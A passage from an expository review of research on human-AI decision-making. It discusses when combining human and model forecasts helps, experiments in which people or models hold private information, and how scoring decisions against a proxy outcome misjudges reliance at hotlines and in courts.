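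If the scientist knew exactly how good the model was, any useful information it added would be enough to improve their forecast. Without that knowledge, they can still be sure of a benefit if the model's forecasts are positively related to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the scientist's. The safe rule is for the scientist to find the part of the model's forecast that their own forecast does not already predict, then adjust their forecast cautiously in that direction.

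Negatively correlated errors help because they make disagreement informative. If the model tends to be too high when the scientist is too low, a model forecast above the scientist's suggests the scientist should raise theirs. "Error" here means how a forecast varies among cases with the same true outcome. Errors are negatively correlated in the house example because, among houses with the same price, those in better condition must be smaller, so a higher figure from the person goes with a lower one from the model.

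When the errors are positively correlated, a safe rule exists only if

shared error < (model's link to the truth) × (share of noise in the person's forecasts).

The left side is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person thinks possible, and the model's link to the truth is the smallest covariance with the truth that they think possible. The more errors the two share, the more accurate the model or the less accurate the person has to be. Byun and Wilder see this as a step towards automation, since the person then benefits mainly because their own judgement is poor. The standard is demanding because it requires a guarantee, and a doctor who thinks a model will probably help might reasonably use it without one.

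They then measured how the errors of people and language models correlate in practice. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.963. On 43 social science experiments, where people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of each effect, the correlation was 0.216. Both correlations are positive, which makes it harder for the pair to do better than either alone.

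The ForecastBench result deserves little weight. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, but answering 50% to every question would give at most 0.25. Telling GPT-5 to go against typical forecasters cut its error to 0.216, which suggests a fault in the data or the scoring. Correlations between forecasters' errors can also exaggerate how much their misjudgements overlap. For example, two people who give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has misjudged anything.

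The social science data are more informative. Adding GPT-5-mini's predictions to the human ones by a cautious rule reduced the error by about 3%. The researchers also tried various prompts to make the models' errors differ from people's, but the correlation between the errors turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset. In that case, the prompt told GPT-5-mini to contradict typical forecasters. The mean squared error of its own predictions rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but adding them to the human ones now reduced the error by about 6%. The gain is small and comes from only 43 experiments, but it fits the theory that a less accurate model can be a better partner.

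What a person learns about how a model's errors relate to their own on some topics may not hold on another. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining the person's and the model's forecasts on all topics but one, then applied it to the one left out. The formula did about as well as one fitted to the topic itself for studies of agenda setting, but its error was about six times as large for studies of attitudes to immigration.

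## What happened when experiments gave people information the model lacked?

Byun and Wilder combined human and machine forecasts with a formula. At a hotline or in a hospital, a person has to combine them by judgement, and only experiments can show how well people do that. A few researchers have deliberately given either the person or the model information that the other lacked, with very different results. Laypeople pricing houses made good use of extra facts, but professional radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them.

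### The average pair

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person with an AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and this is the baseline for comparison.

That average combines two groups of comparisons with opposite results. In 121 comparisons, the person alone did better than the AI alone, and the pair beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average. In the other 249, the AI alone did better than the person alone, and the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. The table shows the share of correct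 answers in two of those tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The meta-analysis cannot show whether private information helps, because the researchers did not record whether the person had facts about the case that the AI lacked. They did record the type of task, the kind of data, the participants' expertise, whether the AI provided an explanation, and several other features. In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues report results for a similar set of features, which also excludes private information.

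Most experiments in the count by Guerdan and colleagues left out private information, so the shortfall of 0.23 probably describes mostly pairs in which the person had no extra facts to contribute. Private information may also explain part of the split between the two groups, because a person who has extra facts is more likely to outperform the AI. An experimenter can test this only by varying whether people have that information.

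### Three facts about a house

Holstein and colleagues recruited 664 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and through social media, including Facebook groups for home buyers. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction, then entered their own price. The model lacked three of these facts: the number of full bathrooms, a rating of the materials and finish, and the type of heating. The model was 69.8% accurate, compared with 80.6% for a version trained on all eight facts.

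The researchers chose the houses so that the three missing facts would have raised the model's prediction for half of them and lowered it for the other half. Otherwise, participants might have done well by always guessing higher than the model.

Participants learned the true price after each guess for the first 12 houses, but not for the next 12, which provided the results. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group received no information about what the model lacked, another read a message at the start naming the three missing facts, and the third read that message and also saw the three facts highlighted for every house. All three groups came closer to the true prices than the model did.

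| Group | Average improvement on the model's error |
|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,466 |
| One prompt at the start | $15,560 |
| Prompt at the start and with every house | $20,226 |

The differences between the groups were small enough that they could be due to chance. Even participants who were told nothing about the model's inputs set higher prices for houses with more bathrooms and better finishes than the model's prediction alone would explain. They apparently learned what to correct from twelve rounds of feedback on eight facts.

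They were also right to pay little attention to the heating. In comments after the task, 62% of all participants mentioned bathrooms and 51% mentioned the finish, but only 4% mentioned heating. Adding the type of heating to the model would have improved its accuracy by only 0.8%, because the other features already reflected most of what it could add. This is weak evidence that people can recognize redundant information, because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, which gave participants little opportunity to count it twice.

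The repeated prompts changed how people reached their answers. Some participants with a lot of experience browsing homes tended to disregard the model. One, who had seen only the first message, wrote that its predictions were no help because "they were missing information". Experienced participants who saw the prompt with every house were more likely to start from the model's prediction and adjust it for the missing facts. Their prices became easier to predict from the model's prediction and those facts, but not reliably more accurate.

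The single prompt may have done some harm. Among the 492 less experienced participants, those who saw it only at the start made slightly larger errors than those who saw no prompt. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the message reduced their trust in the model without helping them correct its errors. The estimated effect was about twice its standard error, and the other five such comparisons were not statistically significant, so the result may not replicate.

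Nobody in the study priced the houses without a model, so the results show that people improved on the model, but not that people and the model together did better than people would have done alone. The missing facts were also unusually easy to use, since they appeared on the screen as numbers or categories. A developer who had them could have added them to the model, which is impossible with a screener's impression of a caller.

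### A photograph of the house

A photograph of a house is closer to the kind of information that people have at work. It shows the house's style, its condition and some of its surroundings, but not what any of these is worth. Hemmer and colleagues gave people such photographs in an experiment reported in their 2022 preprint, one of the two experiments on unobservables that Guerdan and colleagues counted. In a 2025 paper, Hemmer and colleagues measured how much of the possible benefit people obtained from such a photograph.

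The model in the 2025 experiment predicted a house's listing price from its street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants, again from Prolific, had the same facts. For each of 15 houses, they guessed the price, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final price. The researchers also showed a randomly chosen half of them a photograph of the outside of each house. The table shows the average errors of the 101 people whose answers the researchers analysed.

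| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

When people had the photograph, the pair did reliably better than the model alone and much better than the person alone, which is complementarity in the full sense. Without the photograph, the pair's lead over the model was small and could be due to chance. The pair did better with the photograph even though the model was still considerably more accurate than the people using it. In the meta-analysis, pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the person.

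To see how people achieved this, Hemmer and colleagues calculated how much the person could have contributed to each price. For any one house,

possible gain = model's error − person's error,

if the person's first guess was closer than the model's prediction. Otherwise the possible gain is zero. Suppose the model's prediction is $100,000 too high and the person's first guess is $60,000 too high. The possible gain is $40,000. If the person's final price is $80,000 too high, they have achieved half of it.

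The photograph raised the average possible gain from $42,995 to $61,970 per house, and the share of that gain people achieved from 34% to 45%. Hemmer and colleagues had thought people with extra information might become less willing to use the model, but this did not happen.

The total improvement was smaller than those shares suggest, because participants also made some of the model's better predictions worse. With the photograph, they gained $27,860 in accuracy per house where their own guesses had been closer than the model's and lost $12,789 elsewhere, for a net gain of $15,071, or about 9% of the model's error. Without the photograph, the losses cancelled nearly four-fifths of the gains.

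The experiment was fairly small, and the researchers excluded 19 of the 120 recruits for impossible prices or extreme errors, including 12 from the group with photographs. The experiment also used the seller's asking price as the correct answer. A photograph that makes a house look attractive may help people predict what the seller hopes to get more than what a buyer will pay.

A second experiment by the same team varied skill instead of information. People sorted 15 distorted pictures into categories such as dog, car and airplane, with help from one of two AI models. Both models were wrong about four of the 15 pictures, but the researchers had trained one, the complementary model, to do well on pictures that people find hard. People working alone were wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 24.7% with the ordinary model and 14.6% with the complementary one. People who worked with the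 complementary model achieved 89% of the possible gain from doing so, compared with 45% for the participants who had photographs of houses.

The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap has a plausible explanation. When a picture obviously shows a dog and the model answers "car", a person can see that the model is wrong. A person can also see from a photograph that a shabby house should cost less than average, but not how much to subtract, or whether the model's estimate is already low because houses on that street are cheap.

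### Averaging instead of adjusting

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose a reason why people waste some of what they know. Their hypothesis is that people tend to follow a fixed rule:

final prediction = w × model's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction,

where the weight w stays the same from case to case. They call this naïve advice weighting. It is naïve because w does not depend on whether the person has valuable private information about the case in question.

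Suppose a model prices two houses at $300,000 each, and a person always averages their own estimate with the model's. The person knows that the first house's roof has fallen in and estimates $190,000. The true value is $200,000, but averaging gives $245,000, which is $45,000 too high because half the weight goes to a price that doesn't account for the roof. The person has no extra information about the second house and estimates $340,000. The model's price is correct, so averaging gives $320,000, which is worse than copying the model. By always averaging, the person relies on the model too much for the first house and too little for the second.

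A better method is to start from the model's prediction and change it only for information the model lacks. A person who thinks a ruined roof takes $100,000 off the price should answer $200,000 for the first house and keep the model's prediction for the second. Adding worked better than averaging in the x + z example for the same reason.

The house-price experiments fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. When a person's own guess and the model's prediction are both too high or both too low, moving halfway from the guess to the prediction achieves exactly half of the possible gain. Hemmer and colleagues measured 45%, which is close to half, but people who followed the model completely in some cases and ignored it in others could produce the same average. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants set higher prices for houses with more bathrooms. They could have been adjusting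 the model's prediction, or they could equally have been averaging it with a guess of their own that already reflected the bathrooms. The researchers did not ask for a separate first guess, so the data cannot show which of these participants did.

As one remedy, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that an organization ask people how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for information it has not used, rather than ask for their own forecast. The organization then feeds the answer into the algorithm. The paper proves, for simplified models of forecasting, that this gives more accurate results when human judgement contains random error. Someone asked how much the ruined roof changes the house's price needs to judge only the roof, while someone pricing the house from scratch must also judge the effects of its size, age and location, and may make a mistake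 about each.

Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than 100, that assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced the assessment. These assessments were correct 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback. In another, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the results were worse than when people wrote the summaries themselves. The 2026 update found that pairs of people and AI tended to do better when they divided the work, although the experiments that did this may differ from the rest in other ways.

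### When the model has the extra information

Conversely, a model may use records that a person cannot open or would struggle to interpret. Guo and colleagues created this situation in their house-price experiment with 421 people. They disguised the year of the last remodelling and the rating of the materials and finish so that only a model could use them.

Each participant worked with one of two models. The first used all six features, and the second used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that it would not be more accurate than the second. The average error was 14.3% of the price for the first model and 14.5% for the second. But the first model could add more to people's own guesses. A perfect user who already had those guesses could have reduced the average error by a further 4.6 percentage points with the first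 model's predictions, and by only 2.0 points with the second's.

Participants obtained much less of that advantage. Their average error fell by 6.24 percentage points with the first model and by 5.96 with the second. Both reductions are larger than the perfect user's because they are measured from people's original guesses, whereas the perfect user's gain is measured after correcting any regular mistakes in those guesses, such as a habit of guessing too low. Much of the participants' improvement therefore probably came from correcting mistakes that either model would have revealed, and had little to do with the disguised features.

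The researchers also varied the explanation that came with the prediction. One group saw no explanation. A second group saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which lists how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the prediction. A third group saw the same list, with highlights on the features through which the model contributed most beyond what people's guesses already reflected. The researchers identified these features using guesses they had collected from other people beforehand.

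| Explanation, with the model that used all six features | Fall in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.96 |
| SHAP | 5.88 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 |

The ordinary explanation was no better than no explanation. It described how the model had arrived at its figure, but not which parts of the figure were new to the participant. The highlights marked those parts, and they improved the result by about one percentage point.

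With the second model, participants who saw the highlights reduced their error by only 5.31 points, less than the average for that model. Highlighting what a model adds may therefore help little, or even distract people, when the model adds little.

Everyone saw the model's prediction on their second look at a house, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. This was true of every group, so it does not affect the comparisons between them. But Guo and colleagues measured improvement over people's first guesses, so these figures do not show whether the pairs did better than the model alone.

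### Radiologists and fact-checkers

Participants in the house-price experiments were mostly amateurs, whereas Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists judged chest X-rays, and the researchers separately varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which was not available to the AI. On average, the clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not.

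The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, Moehring said in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, which puts their number at more than 225. Most of them would have become more accurate by copying the AI, and their assessments did move towards its predictions. Seeing a prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly when it was confident that the patient did not have the condition. It made them less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

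Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. The second mistake is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled.

A made-up example shows why correlation neglect does the most damage when the AI is uncertain. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also predicts 30%, based only on the same shadow. The correct answer is still 30%, but a radiologist who counts the two figures as separate evidence will arrive at 62% and may treat a healthy patient. If both figures had been 2%, the same mistake would have given 0.4%, which is also wrong but would hardly ever change what the radiologist does.

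Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring told Krass that they sometimes overrode it even when its estimate was 95%. They did so mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. The radiologists, by contrast, were roughly right about the quality of their own evidence but underestimated the AI's.

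Radiologists and fact-checkers would both appear to under-rely on the AI if we looked only at their answers, but they may need different help. Better evidence of the AI's accuracy directly addresses the radiologists' mistake, while fact-checkers may need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who uses the AI. The recommendation for fact-checking is likewise that the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and people decide the rest. People would see the AI's estimate for their cases, but the study found that this adds almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

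The drawback of such a policy is that an AI can be confident because its data leave out an important fact that a person may know, such as a visiting relative or a broken leg. The policy is sensible for X-rays if such cases are rare or if the clinical history seldom overturns a confident prediction. A hospital would need to check this for its own patients before letting the AI decide alone.

### What separates the successes from the failures

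The four experiments with unequal information used different yardsticks, which makes some of them look more successful than others.

| Experiment | Who had extra information | Practice or help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | People, who had three more facts | True prices for 12 practice houses; prompts for some | Better than the model; people alone not measured |
| Hemmer and colleagues | People, who had a photograph | Two practice houses | Better than the person alone and the model alone |
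| Guo and colleagues | The model, which could use two disguised features | Highlights for some | Better than the person alone, with the largest gain from the highlights |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists, who had the clinical history | Professional experience of reading X-rays | The history helped on average; the AI's predictions did not |

Only the photograph experiment fully demonstrates complementarity. All four suggest that useful private information is not enough, because people also have to know how it relates to the model's prediction.

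Holstein and colleagues ran a randomised test of whether telling people what a model lacks would help, and found no reliable improvement. However, the conditions were favourable for learning without being told, since there were only eight facts to look at and the true price appeared after every practice guess. A call screener has hundreds of features to consider and may wait months to learn what happened to a child, if the records ever show it. Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to be more useful in such places, although nobody has shown this. The experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some support to the idea that prompts help, since its highlights showed people which part of a prediction was new to them.

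The importance of feedback is likewise an inference from comparing experiments, because none of the four varied feedback within the experiment. The participants who learned the true prices of 12 houses went on to correct the model well, but they also had simpler information than the radiologists did. An experiment that gave feedback to only half its participants could show whether feedback helps.

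In the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations whether or not the participants were experts. Moehring's account of the radiologists suggests a reason. They had learned from years of reading X-rays how far to trust their own judgment, but they could not learn from that experience how far to trust an AI, or how much of its evidence they had already seen. Experience of browsing homes had a similar limitation in the study by Holstein and colleagues. Some experienced participants who did not see a prompt with every house ignored the model.

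The amount of evidence that people and the model share may matter more than any of these. The photograph gave people information that the house-price model did not have in any form. The radiologists and their AI worked mainly from the same image, so much of each prediction repeated what the radiologist had already noticed. Moehring suggests training AI tools to concentrate on information that their users are not already using, even if a more accurate tool is possible. The picture-sorting experiment tested a favourable case for this approach. The two models made the same number of errors on the 15 pictures, but people made about 40% fewer mistakes with the one trained to succeed where people fail.

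## What does a mismatched target do to measured reliance and team performance?

The house-price experiments scored people on the outcome that the model predicted. At the hotline, the model predicts foster-care placement while the screener worries about danger to the child, so a researcher has to choose which of the two to score screeners on. That choice can change whether the same decisions count as good or bad.

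### One set of decisions, two verdicts

Imagine a study in which a screener judges 100 old reports of possible abuse. The researchers somehow know which children were in danger and which later entered foster care. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Entered foster care | Did not enter foster care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not in danger | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

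A model that predicts placement perfectly is right about danger in 12 + 72 = 84 cases. Danger and placement differ in the other 16, the mismatched cases. The screener sees the model's prediction and says whether to investigate. She overrides the model in 10 of the mismatched cases and follows it in all other cases.

If the researchers score her on placement, all 10 overrides are errors and count as under-reliance. She gets 90 cases right, while the model alone gets 100. If they score her on danger, the same overrides correct 10 of the model's mistakes. She then gets 94 cases right, while the model alone gets 84. Her only errors are the six mismatched cases in which she followed the model, and these count as over-reliance.

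Now suppose that the screener working alone would be right about placement in 80 cases and about danger in 88.

| Outcome used for scoring | Screener alone | Model alone | Screener with model | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | 80 | 100 | 90 | No |
| Danger | 88 | 84 | 94 | Yes |

The finer measures of reliance, which use first guesses, have the same problem. Her solo scores imply that she was right about danger in 12 of the 16 mismatched cases and 76 of the other 84. Suppose those were her first guesses, and her 10 overrides were all among the 12 mismatched cases she got right. If her reliance is scored on danger, it is close to ideal, because she switched to the model's answer in all eight cases where she was wrong and it was right, and kept her own in 10 of the 12 where she was right and it was wrong. If it is scored on placement, she seems to have ignored good advice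 half the time, because she was wrong at first in 20 cases and accepted the model's correct advice in only 10.

If *k* is the number of overrides in mismatched cases and *j* is the number in all other cases, then

placement score = 100 − k − j

danger score = 84 + k − j.

Every override lowers the placement score by one point, whatever the reason for it. A second screener who overrode the model in 10 of the 84 ordinary cases would also score 90 on placement and show 10 cases of under-reliance, but would score only 74 on danger. A researcher with only the placement records could not tell the two screeners apart.

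Under these formulas, the two scores for any set of decisions can differ by at most the number of mismatched cases, which is 16 here. If only two cases were mismatched, the choice of outcome would hardly matter. In practice, nobody has a complete record of danger from which to count the mismatched cases.

### Correct overrides that count as errors

In their 2022 paper on reliance, Guerdan and colleagues made the general argument that a researcher can't say someone under-relied on a model without knowing that the model was right. The usual test shows only that it was right about the recorded outcome. Their diagram uses three overlapping circles to show the combinations of truth (whether the construct is present), recorded outcome (whether the proxy is present) and decision (whether the person acts).

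The most important combinations are among the 16 mismatched cases. Suppose that in six of her 10 overrides the screener investigates a family the model did not flag, and in the other four she leaves alone a family it did flag.

| Child | Screener | Cases | Scored on placement | Scored on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In danger, never placed | Investigates, against the model | 6 | Under-reliance | Correct override |
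| In danger, never placed | Does not investigate, with the model | 2 | Correct | Both wrong |
| Not in danger, later placed | Does not investigate, against the model | 4 | Under-reliance | Correct override |
| Not in danger, later placed | Investigates, with the model | 4 | Correct | Both wrong |

Guerdan and colleagues treat the case in the first row as critical, because the screener has found a child in danger and the researcher marks her down for it. In the second and fourth rows, the screener and the model agree and are both wrong, yet the researcher counts their agreement as appropriate reliance. These errors also differ in seriousness, since two of the six agreements leave a child in danger and the other four put a family through an unnecessary investigation.

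Guerdan and colleagues worry that organizations will respond to these scores by pressing staff to follow a model with the wrong target. Their example is young defendants, whom risk tools often rate as dangerous because young people have high re-arrest rates. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider young people less to blame. If the defendant is later re-arrested, the release counts as under-reliance under the usual definition. Guerdan and colleagues attribute this to a poor proxy for "risk to society", but blame is arguably a separate goal, an omitted payoff that even a perfect record of crimes would not capture. In either case, pressure to reduce under-reliance would push judges to give up a principle they had applied on purpose.

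The scoring gets worse when decisions affect outcomes. Suppose the model gives a family a low score because investigations helped similar families in the past. The screener investigates anyway, the family gets help, and the child stays safely at home. The records then contain a low score and no placement, so the model appears to have been right and the screener wrong because her investigation helped.

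Missing outcomes can also make people's decisions look worse than they are. Guerdan and colleagues cite research in which human decisions predicted even the recorded outcome better once analysts accounted for selective labels.

Their paper is an argument and has no data on how often any of this happens. They also raise the opposite possibility, that people who realize a model has the wrong target may stop thinking about its predictions and go along with them.

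### A risk score can change what people aim for

The screener in the example wants the same thing throughout, but seeing predictions of one outcome might lead a real screener to care more about that outcome. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 online participants. About half dealt with defendants awaiting trial, and the rest with applications for government home-improvement loans, which are meant for people on low incomes who cannot get affordable credit from a bank. The instructions described considerations besides risk, since detention harms defendants and refusing a loan defeats the purpose of the scheme.

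A risk score can change a decision by changing the person's estimate of the risk, or by changing how the person acts on a given estimate. Separating these effects requires data on both estimates and decisions, but asking people to estimate a risk before they decide would itself draw their attention to risk. Green and Chen therefore had a quarter of participants estimate risks and the rest make decisions about the same defendants or applicants. Half of each group saw a model's prediction. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a proxy for the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

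Leaving out terms for individual participants and cases, their equation was

log-odds of a refusal = a + b × (perceived risk) + c × (score shown) + d × (perceived risk × score shown),

where a refusal means detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan. If the score only changes estimates of risk, *c* and *d* are zero. A positive *c* means that people who see the score refuse more often at the same perceived risk. A positive *d* means that their refusals rise more steeply as perceived risk rises.

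In the loan task, the score reduced the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. The lower estimates should have reduced rejections, but the rejection rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. At a perceived risk of 30%, an applicant's chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. When Green and Chen simulated the score changing only the estimates, the rejection rate dropped to 14.9%. With the change in how people used those estimates, it was 23.2%.

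In the court task, the score made people more lenient towards defendants who seemed safe and harsher towards those who seemed dangerous. Detention became 6.3 percentage points less likely at a perceived risk of 30% and 8.7 points more likely at 60%. Participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, so Black defendants benefited less from the leniency. In the simulations, the change in weighting reduced detention for both races but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

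Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

Prediction quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.72 to 0.75 in the court task and from 0.75 to 0.83 in the loan task, so an experimenter who collected only predictions would have called both models a success. The decisions did not improve to match. When scored as predictions of default, the loan decisions fell slightly in accuracy, from 72.2% to 70.5%.

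Another possible explanation for the loan result is that the model changed how people used percentages. The decisions hardly changed, while other participants' risk estimates changed a great deal. Participants who put an applicant's risk at 40% without help may have meant only "a bit risky", and may have learned from the model's figures to use lower numbers for the same feeling. In that case, the decision-makers need not have become more cautious. Green and Chen rule out the possibility that the score only made people more confident in their estimates, but no participant gave both an estimate and a decision, so it is hard to know what the decision-makers believed.

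The participants were also laypeople. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment with 340 judges, in which a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. The judges may have given risk more weight, but they may instead have changed their estimates of it. Whether giving risk more weight would be a mistake depends on one's values. Green and Chen object mainly that software would be changing public policy without anyone having debated the change.

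If a similar shift happened at the hotline, a researcher could mistake it for progress. Suppose the screener came to think more about placement and overrode the model in 4 of the mismatched cases instead of 10. Her placement score would rise from 90 to 96, but her danger score would fall from 94 to 88, which is no better than she does alone.

### Predicting re-arrest and passing sentence

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, did ask the same people for two kinds of answer, although both were predictions. For each of 40 offenders from Pennsylvania court records, 531 online participants gave the percentage chance of re-arrest within three years and then a yes-or-no prediction. The bonus rewarded accuracy on both, so the best strategy was to answer "yes" whenever their estimate was above 50%. When participants put the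 chance below 50%, they still predicted re-arrest 26% of the time. This adds to the doubt about inferring people's decisions from the percentages they give.

The form of the answer also affected how much participants seemed to rely on the model. About half of them answered first without the model and could then revise. On average they moved their percentages 37% of the way towards the model's, a substantial weight of advice. But their yes-or-no answers matched the model's in 61.7% of cases before they saw its estimate and 65.4% afterwards, so by that measure they barely used it. Participants saw the model's percentage but no yes-or-no recommendation, which may partly explain the difference. Both calculations used re-arrest as the recorded outcome, so measures of reliance can give different results even when the outcome is the same.

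The court records also included the judges' sentences, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare them with the predictions. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines depend mainly on the gravity of the offence and the offender's prior record. Among offenders with similar prior records, each step up the state's scale of gravity raised the odds of a jail or prison sentence by 63%, but raised the odds that a participant would predict re-arrest by only 5%.

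Drug cases make the difference concrete.

| Drug charge | Offenders whom judges incarcerated | Offenders re-arrested within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Felony | 68% | 47% |
| Misdemeanour | 21% | 45% |

The judges were three times as likely to incarcerate people convicted of the more serious charge, much as the guidelines intend. A judge who sentenced only on the risk of re-arrest would treat the two groups almost alike, so a researcher who scored the actual sentences as predictions of re-arrest would count many of them as mistakes.

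These judges were not using the model in the experiment, so the comparison does not show how a risk score would have changed their sentences. Fogliato and colleagues make the related point about their own participants that a score might greatly change what people predict but have little effect on sentences that depend mostly on something else. Participants in such experiments also have little to weigh against risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that participants receive only facts that are relevant to risk and consistent from case to case, while judges also read police reports and victims' statements.

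### When people disagree about the right answer

Everyone in the hotline example agrees on what danger means, but people disagree about what makes a comment toxic. For toxicity, the majority view of several raters usually serves as both the model's target and the experimenter's answer key.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system that makes the choice of raters explicit. It learns how each rater in a dataset tends to label comments. A moderator then specifies a "jury", for instance one with more members of a group that is often harassed, and the system predicts how that jury would vote on a new comment. The juries that moderators chose in the study changed 14% of the classifications.

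That figure is close to the 16% of mismatched cases in the hotline example and would have a similar effect. If an experimenter used the original classifications as the answer key, a moderator who agreed perfectly with the chosen jury would score 86%. The missing 14 points would look like poor judgement or under-reliance, even though the moderator had only sided with different people. The study does not establish which jury is right.

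### Judging how people use a prediction

If no single record can settle who was right, a researcher might instead examine how people reach their decisions. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard of this kind called "critical use", a person's ability to weigh a model's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model does not. The screeners who discounted a high score because it included a father who was in jail would meet this standard. So would a screener who accepted the score after considering whether the caller had said anything new and deciding they had not. Someone who overrode the same score out of dislike for computers would not meet it, even if the override turned out well.

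The researchers ran a randomized online experiment on child-maltreatment screening to test whether people can learn critical use. Novices practised making decisions with a model's help. They worked through cases much faster than they would at a hotline, and their decisions affected no real families. They could read written accounts of each case, which the model did not have. With practice, the novices came to disagree with the model in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their explanations indicated that they used the written accounts to learn when to rely on the model's predictions.

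This experiment resembles the hotline setting more closely than most do, because participants have private information and the design does not assume that the model's target is what a screener cares about. It also suggests that novices can learn to disagree usefully with the model without being told which cases were actually dangerous.

The comparison with experienced workers is weak because resembling them is evidence of good judgement only if their own judgement is good, and the experiment did not establish that the disagreements would have protected any children. The workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed in Allegheny County in 2022 had several false beliefs about their tool after years of using it. Novices who learn to disagree as such workers do might also acquire their mistakes and prejudices. Explanations are imperfect evidence of how people decided, because people can think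 of a respectable reason afterwards. Practice on a website also cannot show how novices would behave with a real caller on the line and a supervisor who expected them to follow the score.

Guerdan and colleagues (2023) recommend measuring both the process and the outcome of a decision. A process measure might assess how a person weighed the relevant factors or whether they treated the family fairly, while an outcome measure would assess whether the decision did any good. The two measures can differ, since a careful decision may turn out badly.

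### Can an unmeasured goal excuse any override?

A sceptical manager could object that any screener who ignores the model can claim to have been thinking of danger rather than placement, and nobody can prove otherwise because nobody records danger. The second screener in the example, whose 10 overrides made things worse, could offer the same defence as the first. The objection is worth taking seriously because experts have a long record of overriding formulas too often while believing they are right.

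But researchers can check a claim about danger against other records. If the first screener can recognize danger that the model misses, the children she flags against its advice should arrive in hospital with injuries more often than other children with the same score. The children the second screener flags should show no such difference. The swap test that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency doctors could test this, with injuries instead of placement as the outcome.

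The result could also count against the screener. In Allegheny County, injuries are more common among children with high placement scores, so a screener who justified her overrides by citing danger to the child would have to show that they add information about danger beyond what the score already provides. If she could not, her justification would be much weaker.

A second outcome is also imperfect. A successful investigation may prevent the injury that would have shown that the screener was right, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one.

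A researcher can check whether a judge's decisions follow the goal the judge claims to have, even though no later event can show whether the judge gave the right weight to a defendant's liberty or blame. For example, Pennsylvania records the gravity of each offence, and sentences there follow it closely, which supports judges who say they weigh gravity. Judges there must also give written reasons when they depart from the guidelines. If a judge's departures were unrelated to gravity, prior record or any of the stated reasons, the judge could not credibly defend them by appealing to goals that the model leaves out.

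## What happens in real decisions, where both gaps are present?

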